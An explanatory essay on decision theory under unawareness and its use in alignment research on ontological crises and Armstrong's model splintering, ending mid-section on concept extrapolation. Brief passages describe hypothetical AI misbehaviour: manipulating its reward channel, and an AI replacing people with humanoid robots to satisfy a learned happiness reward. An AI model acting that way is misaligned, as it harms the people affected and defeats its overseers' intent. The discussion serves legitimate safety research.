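# Alignment research that draws on decision theory under unawareness

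## What unawareness is and how beliefs should change when awareness grows

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The textbook version assumes the agent has a complete list of the ways the world might be, attaches a probability to each, and takes the action with the best expected result. Nobody has such a list, and theories of unawareness drop the assumption. They deal with people, firms or machines that have failed to conceive of some possibility that matters to their choice, and with what they should believe once they think of it. Economists and computer scientists have modeled unawareness since the late 1980s, but most philosophers who work on it started only in the last decade or so. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, have drawn on the work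 of both groups.

An agent is unaware of a possibility if they have never conceived of it, whereas an uncertain agent has conceived of the possibility but does not know whether it is true. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) illustrate unawareness with Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904. Some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative, and the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision. We can safely assume that the people in charge had never thought of global warming, so they had no opinion about it rather than considering it unlikely.

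They count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, a physicist of 1850 with no concept of an electron is unaware of electrons, and someone who has forgotten a familiar dinner option is unaware of that option. An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions she has conceived of at a given time, and awareness growth occurs when she conceives of new ones.

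Someone who is unaware of an event behaves differently from someone who gives it probability zero. A person who gives rain zero probability is certain that it will stay dry and would bet everything she owns on that, whereas a person unaware of rain has no view about "no rain" either. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes an agent unaware of an event as acting as if she gives no weight to either the event or its opposite. In principle, then, an observer can tell the two conditions apart by watching which bets a person takes.

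### Why the usual rule for learning fails

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, and that she changes them by conditionalization. If P is her credence function before she learns some evidence E, her new credence in any proposition B should be

P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E).

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew gives the example of guessing the politics of a friend called Jan. You assign probability 3/12 to her being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. Then you learn for certain that she is not a conservative. Conditionalization raises your probabilities to 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist, which keeps the ratio between them at 3 to 2.

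Suppose an agent has conceived of only two rival hypotheses, X and Y, so her credence in "X or Y" is 1. She then thinks of a third hypothesis, Z, which is incompatible with both. Credences in incompatible propositions cannot add up to more than 1, so she must give Z a credence of 0. No later evidence can raise her credence in Z. Whatever E she learns, "Z and E" is at most as probable as Z, so P(Z and E) is 0, and P(Z | E), which is P(Z and E) divided by P(E), is also 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the proof and applies it to general relativity. A physicist who had never thought of Einstein's theory would have to give it zero credence on first hearing of it and keep it there, however well it did in experiments.

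Z was not among the agent's propositions before, so she had no credence in it, not even zero. Conditionalization therefore can't determine what credence Z should now get, because it only moves credence among propositions she already has. She needs a rule that brings in new propositions.

### Expansion, refinement and richer state spaces

Suppose you rent an apartment and wonder whether to buy one. You have two possibilities in mind, that the rent will go up and that it won't. Then you realize that your landlord might sell the place. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion, because the new possibility lies outside those you were considering. Later you hear that the central bank might raise interest rates. This is refinement, because each possibility you already had splits in two, one with higher rates and one without.

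*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents another example, from the philosopher Richard Bradley, that shows the difference between splitting old possibilities and adding new ones. Tomorrow may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If you then realize that the day may also be humid or not, each possibility splits in two, which makes sixteen. If you instead realize that the day might be misty, and mist excludes the other four kinds of weather, you keep the old eight unchanged and add two, misty and hot or misty and cold, which makes ten.

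Economists have modeled unawareness using state spaces. A state is a full description of how things might stand, in whatever vocabulary the agent has, and a state space is the set of all such states. Most of decision theory uses one state space. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use many, ordered from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. A projection from each richer space to each poorer one below it maps every richer state to the one poorer state that it describes in more detail. Several rich states can map to the same poor state, and every poor state has at least one rich state that maps to it.

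Schipper's 2025 note gives a small example. Let p be "the rent goes up" and q be "interest rates rise" (the labels are only for illustration). The poor space has two states, p and not-p, to which the agent gives credences of 2/3 and 1/3. She cannot express q in this space, so she cannot assign it a probability. The rich space has four states. One acceptable set of credences gives 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 to each of the other three. Summing the credences of the two states that project to p gives 3/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, the same as before.

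Heifetz and his co-authors built this construction for games, where one player may know of a move that the other has never thought of, and where each player's beliefs about the other's awareness matter. Steele and Stefánsson use the basic construction for a single agent whose awareness changes over time. They also replace the usual objective possible worlds with possibilities as the agent sees them, which is controversial.

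### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for what to do when awareness grows comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who defended it in papers of 2013 and 2015 and named it reverse Bayesianism. The agent keeps the ratios between her credences in the possibilities she already had. In symbols, if A and B exclude each other and each had some positive credence, with P for her credences before the growth and P⁺ for those after it, then

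P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

A doctor is considering two diagnoses and assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She then thinks of a third disease and assigns it 0.2. She divides the remaining 0.8 between the first two in their original proportion, so they get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The first diagnosis is still one and a half times as likely as the second.

Reverse Bayesianism is so named because it adds a possibility and scales the others down, reversing conditionalization, which removes a possibility and scales the others up. In the example of Jan run backwards, you begin with only liberal and centrist in mind, at 3/5 and 2/5. If "conservative" then occurs to you and you give it 7/12, the remaining 5/12 splits three to two, into 3/12 and 2/12. These are the credences that the original example had before conditionalization.

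When awareness grows by refinement, the old credences need not shrink. If you gave 0.2 to a cold and cloudy day, you still give it 0.2 after you think of humidity, but you now split that 0.2 in some way between a humid version of the day and a dry one.

The rule fixes only the ratios among the old possibilities, which leaves open how much credence the new one should get. The doctor could have given the new disease 0.01, leaving 0.594 and 0.396, or 0.9, leaving 0.06 and 0.04, and still followed the rule. In many decisions, the credence in the new possibility matters most. Schipper lists the fact that the rule leaves this credence open as one of its two main features. The other is that it relies heavily on credences the agent formed from a defective list. He notes that Surajeet Chakravarty, David Kelsey and Joshua Teitelbaum (2022) had to add a further assumption to determine the new credence.

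The philosophical argument for keeping the ratios between the old probabilities is that an agent should change only what her experience gives her reason to change. Thinking of a third disease seems to give her no reason to favor one of the old diagnoses over the other. Karni and Vierø argue from preferences instead. They assume that an agent's preferences among actions stay the same when new states appear, so far as only the old states are concerned, and they derive the rule for beliefs from assumptions of that kind. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, single out as central the axiom that attitudes to risk do not vary with awareness. There is a little experimental evidence for this axiom. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested it in 2017 and could not reject it, though the test involved only a mild change in awareness, in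 which subjects learned of extra outcomes in some lotteries.

Francetich and Schipper have since applied reverse Bayesianism to a setting in which a principal offers a menu of contracts to an agent whose type she does not know. The agent can make her aware of types she had missed, but she has some reason to be suspicious because he may have his own motives for doing so. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the rule only to types she cannot rule out after the disclosure. Karni and Vierø (2017) also extended their theory to agents who know that they are unaware of something, as Schipper (2024) recounts in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*.

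### Where the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your birthday party, which had not occurred to you. Now an affair looks less likely relative to their simply being warm friends. This ratio has changed even though nothing about your reasoning seems irrational. Steele and Stefánsson's scientific example is special relativity, which changed how physicists compared two propositions they already understood: that the measured speed of light is the same for every observer, and that it depends on how the observer moves.

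A defender can answer that in these cases awareness first grew, leaving the ratios intact, and the person then learned something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this contrived, since nothing prompts the supposed second step of learning. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, the economist Piermont (2019) accepts that becoming aware of something can itself be informative, and he offers a more general rule that reduces to reverse Bayesianism when there is no such information.

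Mahtani's objection is harder to get around. In the example, you are spending the night at the flat that your friend Bob rents and shares with his only landlord. In the morning, you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

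If the rule applies to every proposition you had before, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equal in credence, because they were equal before. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the other tenant, the possibility you have just become aware of, must get zero credence.

Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions, as in the formula above, does not solve the problem. "Landlord" and "a tenant" are mutually exclusive, had equal probability, and together cover every possibility, so each must stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also mutually exclusive and had equal probability, so "Bob" must be at 0.5 too. This again leaves no probability for the other tenant.

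The obvious repair is to drop one of the two comparisons, so that "landlord" and "Bob" stay equally probable while "a tenant" becomes more probable. If the other tenant gets 0.2, "landlord" and "Bob" drop to 0.4 each and "a tenant" rises to 0.6. That looks right, because there are more tenants than you thought. An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's theory gives this result. It restricted the rule to pairs of propositions between which the new possibility does not discriminate, and "another tenant" does not discriminate between "landlord" and "Bob" because it is incompatible with both.

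Mahtani then gives another example with the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair British ten pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and because you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, you also give 0.5 to the coin landing lion up. Now you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The method that worked in the flat example would keep heads and lion equal, at 0.4 each if Stonehenge gets 0.2. But it is absurd for your credence in heads to fall below one half because of a fact about engravings. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the credence you give to Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion.

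| Possibilities (old, old, new) | Before | After, if the two specific possibilities keep their ratio | After, if the two broad categories keep theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, Bob, another tenant | 0.5, 0.5, none | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (plausible) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Heads, lion, Stonehenge | 0.5, 0.5, none | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (plausible) |

Both rows have the same starting credences and logical relations, yet the sensible answers differ, so no restriction based only on credences and logical form can pick the right column each time. The coin case also counts against a weaker principle that Steele and Stefánsson consider, on which credences conditional on "how things were before" should stay fixed. Here, how things were before is "heads or lion." Your credence in a lion given that disjunction was 0.5, but in the table's plausible answer it is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375.

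Mahtani thinks that your background attitudes, which the model leaves out, determine how your credences should move. Even before the possibility of another tenant crosses your mind, you are disposed to be more or less surprised by one. You would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant if Bob lives in what looks like communal housing, but astonished if you have visited his small flat for years. She suggests that in many supposed cases of unawareness, you had some attitude to the proposition all along. She does not extend the claim to radically new concepts, where a rule would be most useful.

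Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, is more hopeful. He separates awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises her picture of the possibilities and how they relate, then extends her credences to the revised picture. The flat and coin cases differ at the first stage, so a rule like reverse Bayesianism could still govern the second. This diagnosis seems fair, though it leaves much of the problem to the first stage, which the original rule didn't address.

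One could also retreat to a principle closer to Karni and Vierø's own formulation, which concerns only the most specific possibilities the agent has, but Pettigrew argues against that too. Suppose you know nothing about Jan and assign probability 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still know nothing about Jan, so you assign 1/4 to each of the four positions. The probability of "liberal" has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and its ratio to that of "conservative" from 1 to 2. Pettigrew considers this reasonable because you would have assigned the same probabilities had you known of the four positions from the start. His argument depends heavily on the idea that ignorance calls for equal probabilities. A reader who thinks that splitting a category is no evidence for it will say that "liberal" should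 stay at 1/3, as reverse Bayesianism requires, however the two kinds of liberal divide that third between them.

### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

A different approach reserves some credence from the beginning for a catch-all, the proposition that none of the specific hypotheses considered so far is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all into the theory of scientific inference in 1970. With a catch-all on the list, every expansion becomes a refinement, because the new hypothesis was already part of the catch-all.

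Suppose the doctor had given her two diagnoses 0.48 and 0.32 from the outset and kept 0.2 for "something else." When the third disease occurs to her, she can take its credence from the 0.2 and leave the other two unchanged. In a similar example in Schipper's note, an agent drawing from an urn expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with 1/4, and some color she has not yet seen with 1/4. After she draws a green ball, the probabilities of red and blue stay the same, and the remaining 1/4 splits into 1/16 and 3/16, one for green and the other for colors still unseen.

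Reserving credence for the right possibility would also deal with Mahtani's coin example. Someone who had kept a little credence for "tails, but no lion" would take the credence for Stonehenge from that reserve and leave their credence in heads unchanged.

It is hard to say how large the reserve should be. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the problem's "utter intractability." Bayes' rule requires the probability of an observation if some theory nobody has formulated is true, and a scientist cannot easily estimate that, though she can do so for a known theory such as Newton's. Steele and Stefánsson also question whether the catch-all makes sense for the agent at all. To understand "everything else," she would need an idea of all the possibilities outside her own hypotheses, which is exactly what she lacks. They allow a more modest catch-all for agents who suspect they have left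 something out and expect their awareness to grow, but they do not want to build one into every agent.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose open-minded Bayesianism, which lies between these positions. They include the catch-all but give it no definite probability or, in a second version, none at all. The scientist's opinions are then all relative to the theories she has so far. She can say that one is three times as probable as another, but she makes no claim about how probable either is. A new theory comes out of the catch-all and leaves the ratios among the old theories' probabilities unchanged, so the proposal contains reverse Bayesianism. Romanovskiy compares the available versions of the catch-all and considers this one the best, but denies that an agent must always include a catch-all. The drawback is that a scientist who gives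 no definite probability to all her theories being false cannot say how much to bet on the best of them.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks the search for a replacement started from a mistake. She rejects the argument that nobody can assign a sensible credence to the catch-all because nobody knows its content. Evidence can bear on the catch-all even when its content is unknown. She imagines someone holding a wrapped book who has never heard of short stories and can think only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it is devoted to experimental literature, there is good reason to think that the book is something else. Similarly, a physicist impressed by how many successful theories were later abandoned has good reason to think that nobody has yet written down the true theory. Ordinary propositions can also be just as hard to assess as the catch-all. A layperson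 told that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "other."

If that is right, standard Bayesianism can stay as it is. The space of possibilities never changes, and all awareness growth is refinement, in which the agent becomes able to tell more possibilities apart. The zero-credence problem also disappears, since an agent with a catch-all was never certain of "X or Y".

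*On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson's reply to Steele and Stefánsson, criticises their model of unawareness. In the model, an agent's possibilities are those she is aware of, and the laws of probability require her credences in them to sum to 1. So someone who can name only two film genres, comedy and thriller, must be certain that a given film is one or the other, and under standard decision theory she should bet her life on it. But she can fail to think of a third genre without believing that there is none. The objection seems decisive against the model as an account of how people should bet, but it has less force against the model as a description of how a decision looks to someone who has momentarily forgotten that dramas exist. Steele and Stefánsson count such lapses as unawareness. De Canson concedes that a descriptive model can be useful, but thinks most philosophers want an account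 of how agents should decide.

Her defense shows that people can often say something sensible about the catch-all, but it doesn't give a method for assigning it a probability. Without an experimental-minded friend or a track record of failed theories, the doctor's 0.2 is still close to a guess. De Canson mentions in passing that imprecise credences, which represent a belief by a set of probability functions, are worth considering here.

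### How weak the norms are

Pettigrew examined whether six of the arguments philosophers give for conditionalization also support a rule for awareness growth. Some of the arguments appeal to the practical results of updating one way or another, and others to purely epistemic considerations. Some concern the plans an agent should make before learning, and others what she should do afterwards. All six support conditionalization for ordinary evidence, but they support different norms for awareness growth. Some support a norm he calls Anything Goes, under which the old credences place no constraint on the new ones. Others support what he calls a Weak Reflection Principle, which imposes modest constraints, or Conservatism, whose constraints he considers implausibly strict. He concludes that an agent's new credences are much less constrained after awareness growth than after learning evidence.

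Arguments about planning would lose force when awareness grows. The first one Pettigrew discusses, which Peter M. Brown published in 1976, starts from an agent who can list in advance everything she might learn and choose a response to each item. As Steele and Stefánsson observe, nobody can do that for a particular thought she has not yet had.

Some Bayesians do not face this problem, because they hold that an agent's total evidence determines which credences she should have at any moment, for instance the least opinionated ones compatible with it. On this view, she works out her credences afresh on the enlarged list, without using her old ones.

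Schipper's 2025 note, which he labels preliminary, weakens the rule by showing that an agent can follow it and still appear to break it. In the earlier example with p and q, suppose the agent is unsure between two candidate sets of credences for p and not-p. She has confidence 0.9 in an even split and 0.1 in 2/3 against 1/3. She acts on the candidate she trusts most, so p gets 1/2. Then q occurs to her. Because reverse Bayesianism leaves the new credences partly open, each candidate has many legitimate successors on the four richer states. Suppose her 0.9 spreads evenly over ten successors of the even split, 0.09 for each, while the 0.1 all goes to one successor of the other candidate, the earlier set 3/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6. She again acts on the candidate she trusts most, which is now this last one, since 0.1 is more than 0.09. Her credence in p has jumped from 1/2 to 2/3. An onlooker would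 call this a plain violation of reverse Bayesianism, though she followed it for every candidate and for her confidence in the candidates.

The initial doubt can be arbitrarily small. The outcome is the same if she starts with confidence 0.999 in the even split and that confidence is then spread over a thousand successors. Schipper offers the procedure as a generalization for ideas that undermine the basis of a person's opinions, where keeping the old ratios seems least reasonable. The result depends on her acting only on the candidate she is most confident in. If she averaged her candidates by confidence, the probability of p would be about 0.517 both before and after, and the ratio of p to not-p would stay the same. Schipper grants that choosing a single candidate is not quite Bayesian. He still expects the rule of keeping old ratios to become most useful in economics, where results about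 contracts need ratios that people with different awareness can share.

The same problem arises in alignment because an AI system may commit to a plan while its prior lacks hypotheses that would have changed that plan. This worry motivates *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). The problem affects goals as well as beliefs. When a system's model of the world improves, the new model may lack the concepts that defined what the system was supposed to pursue. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis.

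## 2011 to 2023: Ontological crises and model splintering

An agent needs concepts to state its goals as well as its beliefs. Suppose programmers build an agent that models the world with classical physics, and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. The agent then switches to quantum mechanics, where atoms are not fundamental and have no clear definition. If its new model doesn't include atoms, the agent can't tell which states of the world it should bring about.

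*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), by Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. The paper assumes that the agent's goal is a utility function that scores each state in the ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology, the old scores may not apply to any of the new states. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

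One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The agent may also find ways to manipulate the signal.

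### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc keeps the old utility function U and looks for a map φ from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. The agent gives each new state the score of the corresponding old state, so the new utility function is U∘φ. When the correspondence is uncertain, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

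De Blanc finds φ by comparing how the two models behave, ignoring what their states are called. Suppose the agent translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that minimizes the total divergence.

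In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for φ by starting from random maps and making small improvements, and he kept the best result of ten runs. This φ matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The second location maps to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle location has no obvious counterpart, so it maps to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other location has 0, which is the answer most people would give.

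This goal is easy because the right end looks different from everywhere else in both models. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four locations. In the old corridor, that place is both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, these are two different places, and the same φ gives 1 to the place next to the right end and 0.496 to the third from the left. The agent would head for the place next to the right end without registering that its goal had become ambiguous.

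De Blanc reports that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is accurate for the old corridor, where the chance of returning to the starting location is 1 at the ends and about 0.85 in between, but overstated for the new one, where the middle location maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276. He calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will develop better ones. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

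### Armstrong's models and refinements

Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of ontological crises in October 2011, which is listed on LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* page. In 2020, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed a theory that also covers smaller changes of model. The 2020 text opens his five-part sequence *Generalised models*.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when a model changes and the old features, or a reward defined on them, no longer clearly apply. In one of his examples, Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor, which Homer's contemporaries probably thought of as a single thing. The word has since come to cover reputation, personal integrity, chastity and the right to precedence, among other things. A person can easily have one of these without the others, so the AI could no longer determine what to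 do from the instruction.

Armstrong defines a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model more or less works. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes extreme speeds and energies. Q gives the probability of some facts conditional on others, written Q(E₁ | E₂) for subsets E₁ and E₂ of E. For the gas, Q contains the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the four quantities from the other three.

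A new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers the same ground and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers the same ground" precise, Armstrong takes a part of the new environments, E*₀, and a map q from that part to the old environments. The map has to be surjective, meaning that every old environment has at least one counterpart among the new ones. It may have many. He then uses q to express the new model's predictions in the old vocabulary:

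Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q sends into E₁. M* counts as a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law in this way. They add a feature, the volume that one mole of the molecules takes up, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops this feature. A liter of gas at some temperature and pressure is one environment under the ideal gas law, but it corresponds to several under the van der Waals equations, such as a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen.

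Armstrong uses "refinement" more broadly than theorists of awareness growth do. The gas example is a refinement in both senses. But Armstrong's usage also allows the new model to contain environments outside E*₀, which correspond to nothing in the old model. Theorists of awareness growth would call that expansion.

Next, suppose a reward function R gives each old environment a score. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model that satisfies

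R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

The new reward has to agree with the old one wherever the two models overlap. The equation does not constrain R* outside E*₀, so a reward can have many refactorings.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong takes his main example, sorting rubes and bleggs, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow in the dark, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. A simple model has two features, color and texture, and the reward R_red is the number of red objects. A richer model adds shape and glow.

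The obvious refactoring goes on counting red objects. But if every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, then counting the smooth ones gives the same total, and so does any mixture of the form

αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

A rube has all four properties and scores 1, while a blegg has none and scores 0. Some weights can be negative. Armstrong considers the reward R_cube + 0.5R_smooth + 0.5R_dark − R_red, which deducts a point for being red but still gives every rube 1.

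So far the extra features have done no harm, because all these rewards assign the same value to every object the agent expects to meet. Their values differ when the agent meets an unexpected one, such as a furry red cube that does not glow.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Weights of 1/4 each | Mixture that penalizes red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube: red, smooth, cube, dark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
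| Blegg: blue, furry, egg, glowing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd object: red, furry, cube, dark | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Armstrong argues that penalizing red is harmless in an agent that is supposed to find rubes, as long as the old correlations hold. If the agent can see only an object's color, it can infer from Q that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube, so it will still sort the object as a rube.

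Splintering would be far too common if he had defined it as any disagreement between refactorings, because any change to the world would then splinter any reward. A single odd object among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs would be enough. So would an ordinary extra rube, because "count every red object except that one" is also a refactoring of the original reward.

Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which have a simple definition and match the old reward at least approximately. A reward splinters when two natural refactorings disagree by more than a small amount. He admits that "simple" and "approximately" are vague, and suggests measuring the degree of splintering instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In his more technical version, a reward splinters if it has no *unique* natural refactoring. This includes the case in which it has none, which is closer to the situation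 of the agent that wanted to control a temperature and lost its atoms.

Whether a new feature makes a reward ambiguous depends on how the feature relates to the reward. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI gets a reward of 1 when a person clicks to report being happy with an interaction and 0 when they click to report disappointment. If the AI adds a feature for whether the person was in a good mood beforehand, it can predict the clicks better and has no reason to doubt what the reward is for. But if it adds a feature for whether the person smiles, it has to consider whether the reward was for the click or for the smile.

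An agent can also miss an ambiguity by changing its model in small steps. Suppose it learns to count red objects in a place where all the red objects are cubes. If it moves to a more varied place while still noticing only color, the natural extension is to count red objects there too. When it later starts to notice shape, its reward is already clear, so it keeps counting red objects. If it had gone straight from the training data to the full model, it could not have told whether the reward was for redness or for being a cube. Armstrong concludes that an agent should look for splintering by comparing its current model with a model of its training environment, however many models it has had in between.

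### From one imperfect model to the next

Many theories of learning start from an ideal, such as AIXI's set of all computer programs, and try to approximate it. Armstrong prefers to study the step from one imperfect model to the next. He thinks morality has no ideal to approximate. Whether or not moral truths exist, nobody has a system of ethics that a machine could run. People start with partial rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them.

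An ideal can also require more than the task does. A robot that sorts rubes and bleggs needs a way to handle the ambiguous objects that actually come down the line, not a theory of what a blegg ultimately is. But an ideal can be too narrow. AIXI's set of programs contains only what an ordinary computer could calculate, and the laws of physics might allow more.

Armstrong's most interesting reason is that an ideal agent would not notice which changes of model might undermine its goal. AIXI could get from classical physics to quantum mechanics by moving probability from one set of programs to another, but it does this with every observation, so nothing distinguishes this change from the others. He accepts that, given a rich enough set of possibilities, one can always redescribe a change of model afterwards as Bayesian learning. He thinks this is misleading because the agent's difficulty was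 that it lacked a feature and had to work out what to do with it. Theorists of unawareness start from much the same complaint.

Armstrong proposes that an AI ask people for feedback when its reward splinters, because feedback is slow and expensive and is most useful then. If the AI cannot ask, it should act conservatively, and more so the more the reward splinters. Other researchers had already proposed cautious designs, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. Armstrong objects that such designs include a setting for caution but no guidance on how to choose it. His proposal is close to inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the reward it received in training as evidence about the true reward and then maximizes its worst-case result across the candidate rewards.

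Armstrong also considers penalizing environments that would have been improbable in training, using log Q(e) as the score for an environment e. The penalty is meant for cases like an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces them all with humanoid robots. The training data contained no robots, so the reward doesn't penalize them. But he thinks the penalty is almost certainly too restrictive as it stands, because the date is also a feature, and the AI never saw any date after training ended.

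The main weakness of asking for help when a reward splinters is that the agent must first think of the feature that splits it. As long as the agent in the corridor believes there are four locations, it takes "third from the left" and "next to the right end" to be the same place, so it has nothing to ask about. The proposal therefore helps an agent whose awareness has just grown, but not one that is about to act on an incomplete model.

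### Leaving the training data without a new model

Armstrong presented splintering as a general account of what machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution behavior, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. A commenter on the 2020 text thought the connection was weak. In his example, a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by color, then receives pictures of white cats and black dogs. These are well outside its training distribution and it will misclassify them, but it hasn't refined anything, and its features and probabilities haven't changed. The commenter regarded splintering as a change a system makes to itself, whereas a system can go out of distribution just because its inputs change. He added that most deep neural networks never change their set of features, since they do all their learning in the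 equivalent of Q.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. To stop a classifier from meeting strange inputs, you might control its surroundings or have it watch for them, but to prevent dangerous changes of model, you would change how it learns. He agreed that once things have gone wrong, the options, such as switching the system off, might be much the same. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself without being switched off.

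The formalism can handle the classifier, because Armstrong's technical companion to the 2020 text includes a kind of refinement in which the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows. But the commenter is right that this is a different kind of event. Recognizing a white cat requires no new concept, and the classifier could represent its picture from the beginning. Armstrong treats such cases and changes of ontology as two ends of one scale, so his theory covers many cases that don't involve unawareness.

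### The formalism after 2020

In early 2021, in *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong restated the theory in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the transformations between them. He replaced the map q with a relation r, which links environments of one model to compatible environments of another. If A is any set of environments in the first model and B any set in the second, the relation has to satisfy

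Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

Here r(A) is everything in the second model that r links to A, and r⁻¹(B) is everything in the first model that r links to B. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along these links. Any probability that leaves A must arrive in r(A), which may also receive probability from elsewhere.

The conditions turned out to be too strict for ordinary learning. When an agent rules out a possibility, nothing in its new model corresponds to that possibility, so the old probability cannot be transferred. A July 2021 post, *Generalised models: imperfect morphisms and informational entropy*, acknowledges that a Bayesian update fails every consistency condition the post considers. It also defines a "length" for a relation between two models, which measures how far their probabilities diverge along that relation.

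*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a May 2022 critique by a category theorist, argues that the choice of permitted transformations is the weak point. A relation records only whether two environments are compatible, whereas the models are probabilistic. The critique suggests using joint probability distributions over the features of both models instead of relations. It also argues that nobody has yet identified the right class of transformations, and that category theory can contribute little until someone does. With the right class, one could hope to prove that a given way of updating a model is safe, or that no such guarantee is possible.

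In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong told Daniel Filan that he didn't know whether his mathematical formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. He had built it partly to satisfy himself that any change of ontology could be written down in one framework. He thought that how well concepts survive such changes was mostly a question for experiments.

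### Experiments on concept extrapolation

By then Armstrong was at Aligned AI, a for-profit company, where he worked on what he called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new model after the old model has splintered. Some concepts have one clear successor. For example, the concept of energy after relativity is not quite the same as the earlier one, but is plainly continuous with it. Other concepts have several successors, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold.

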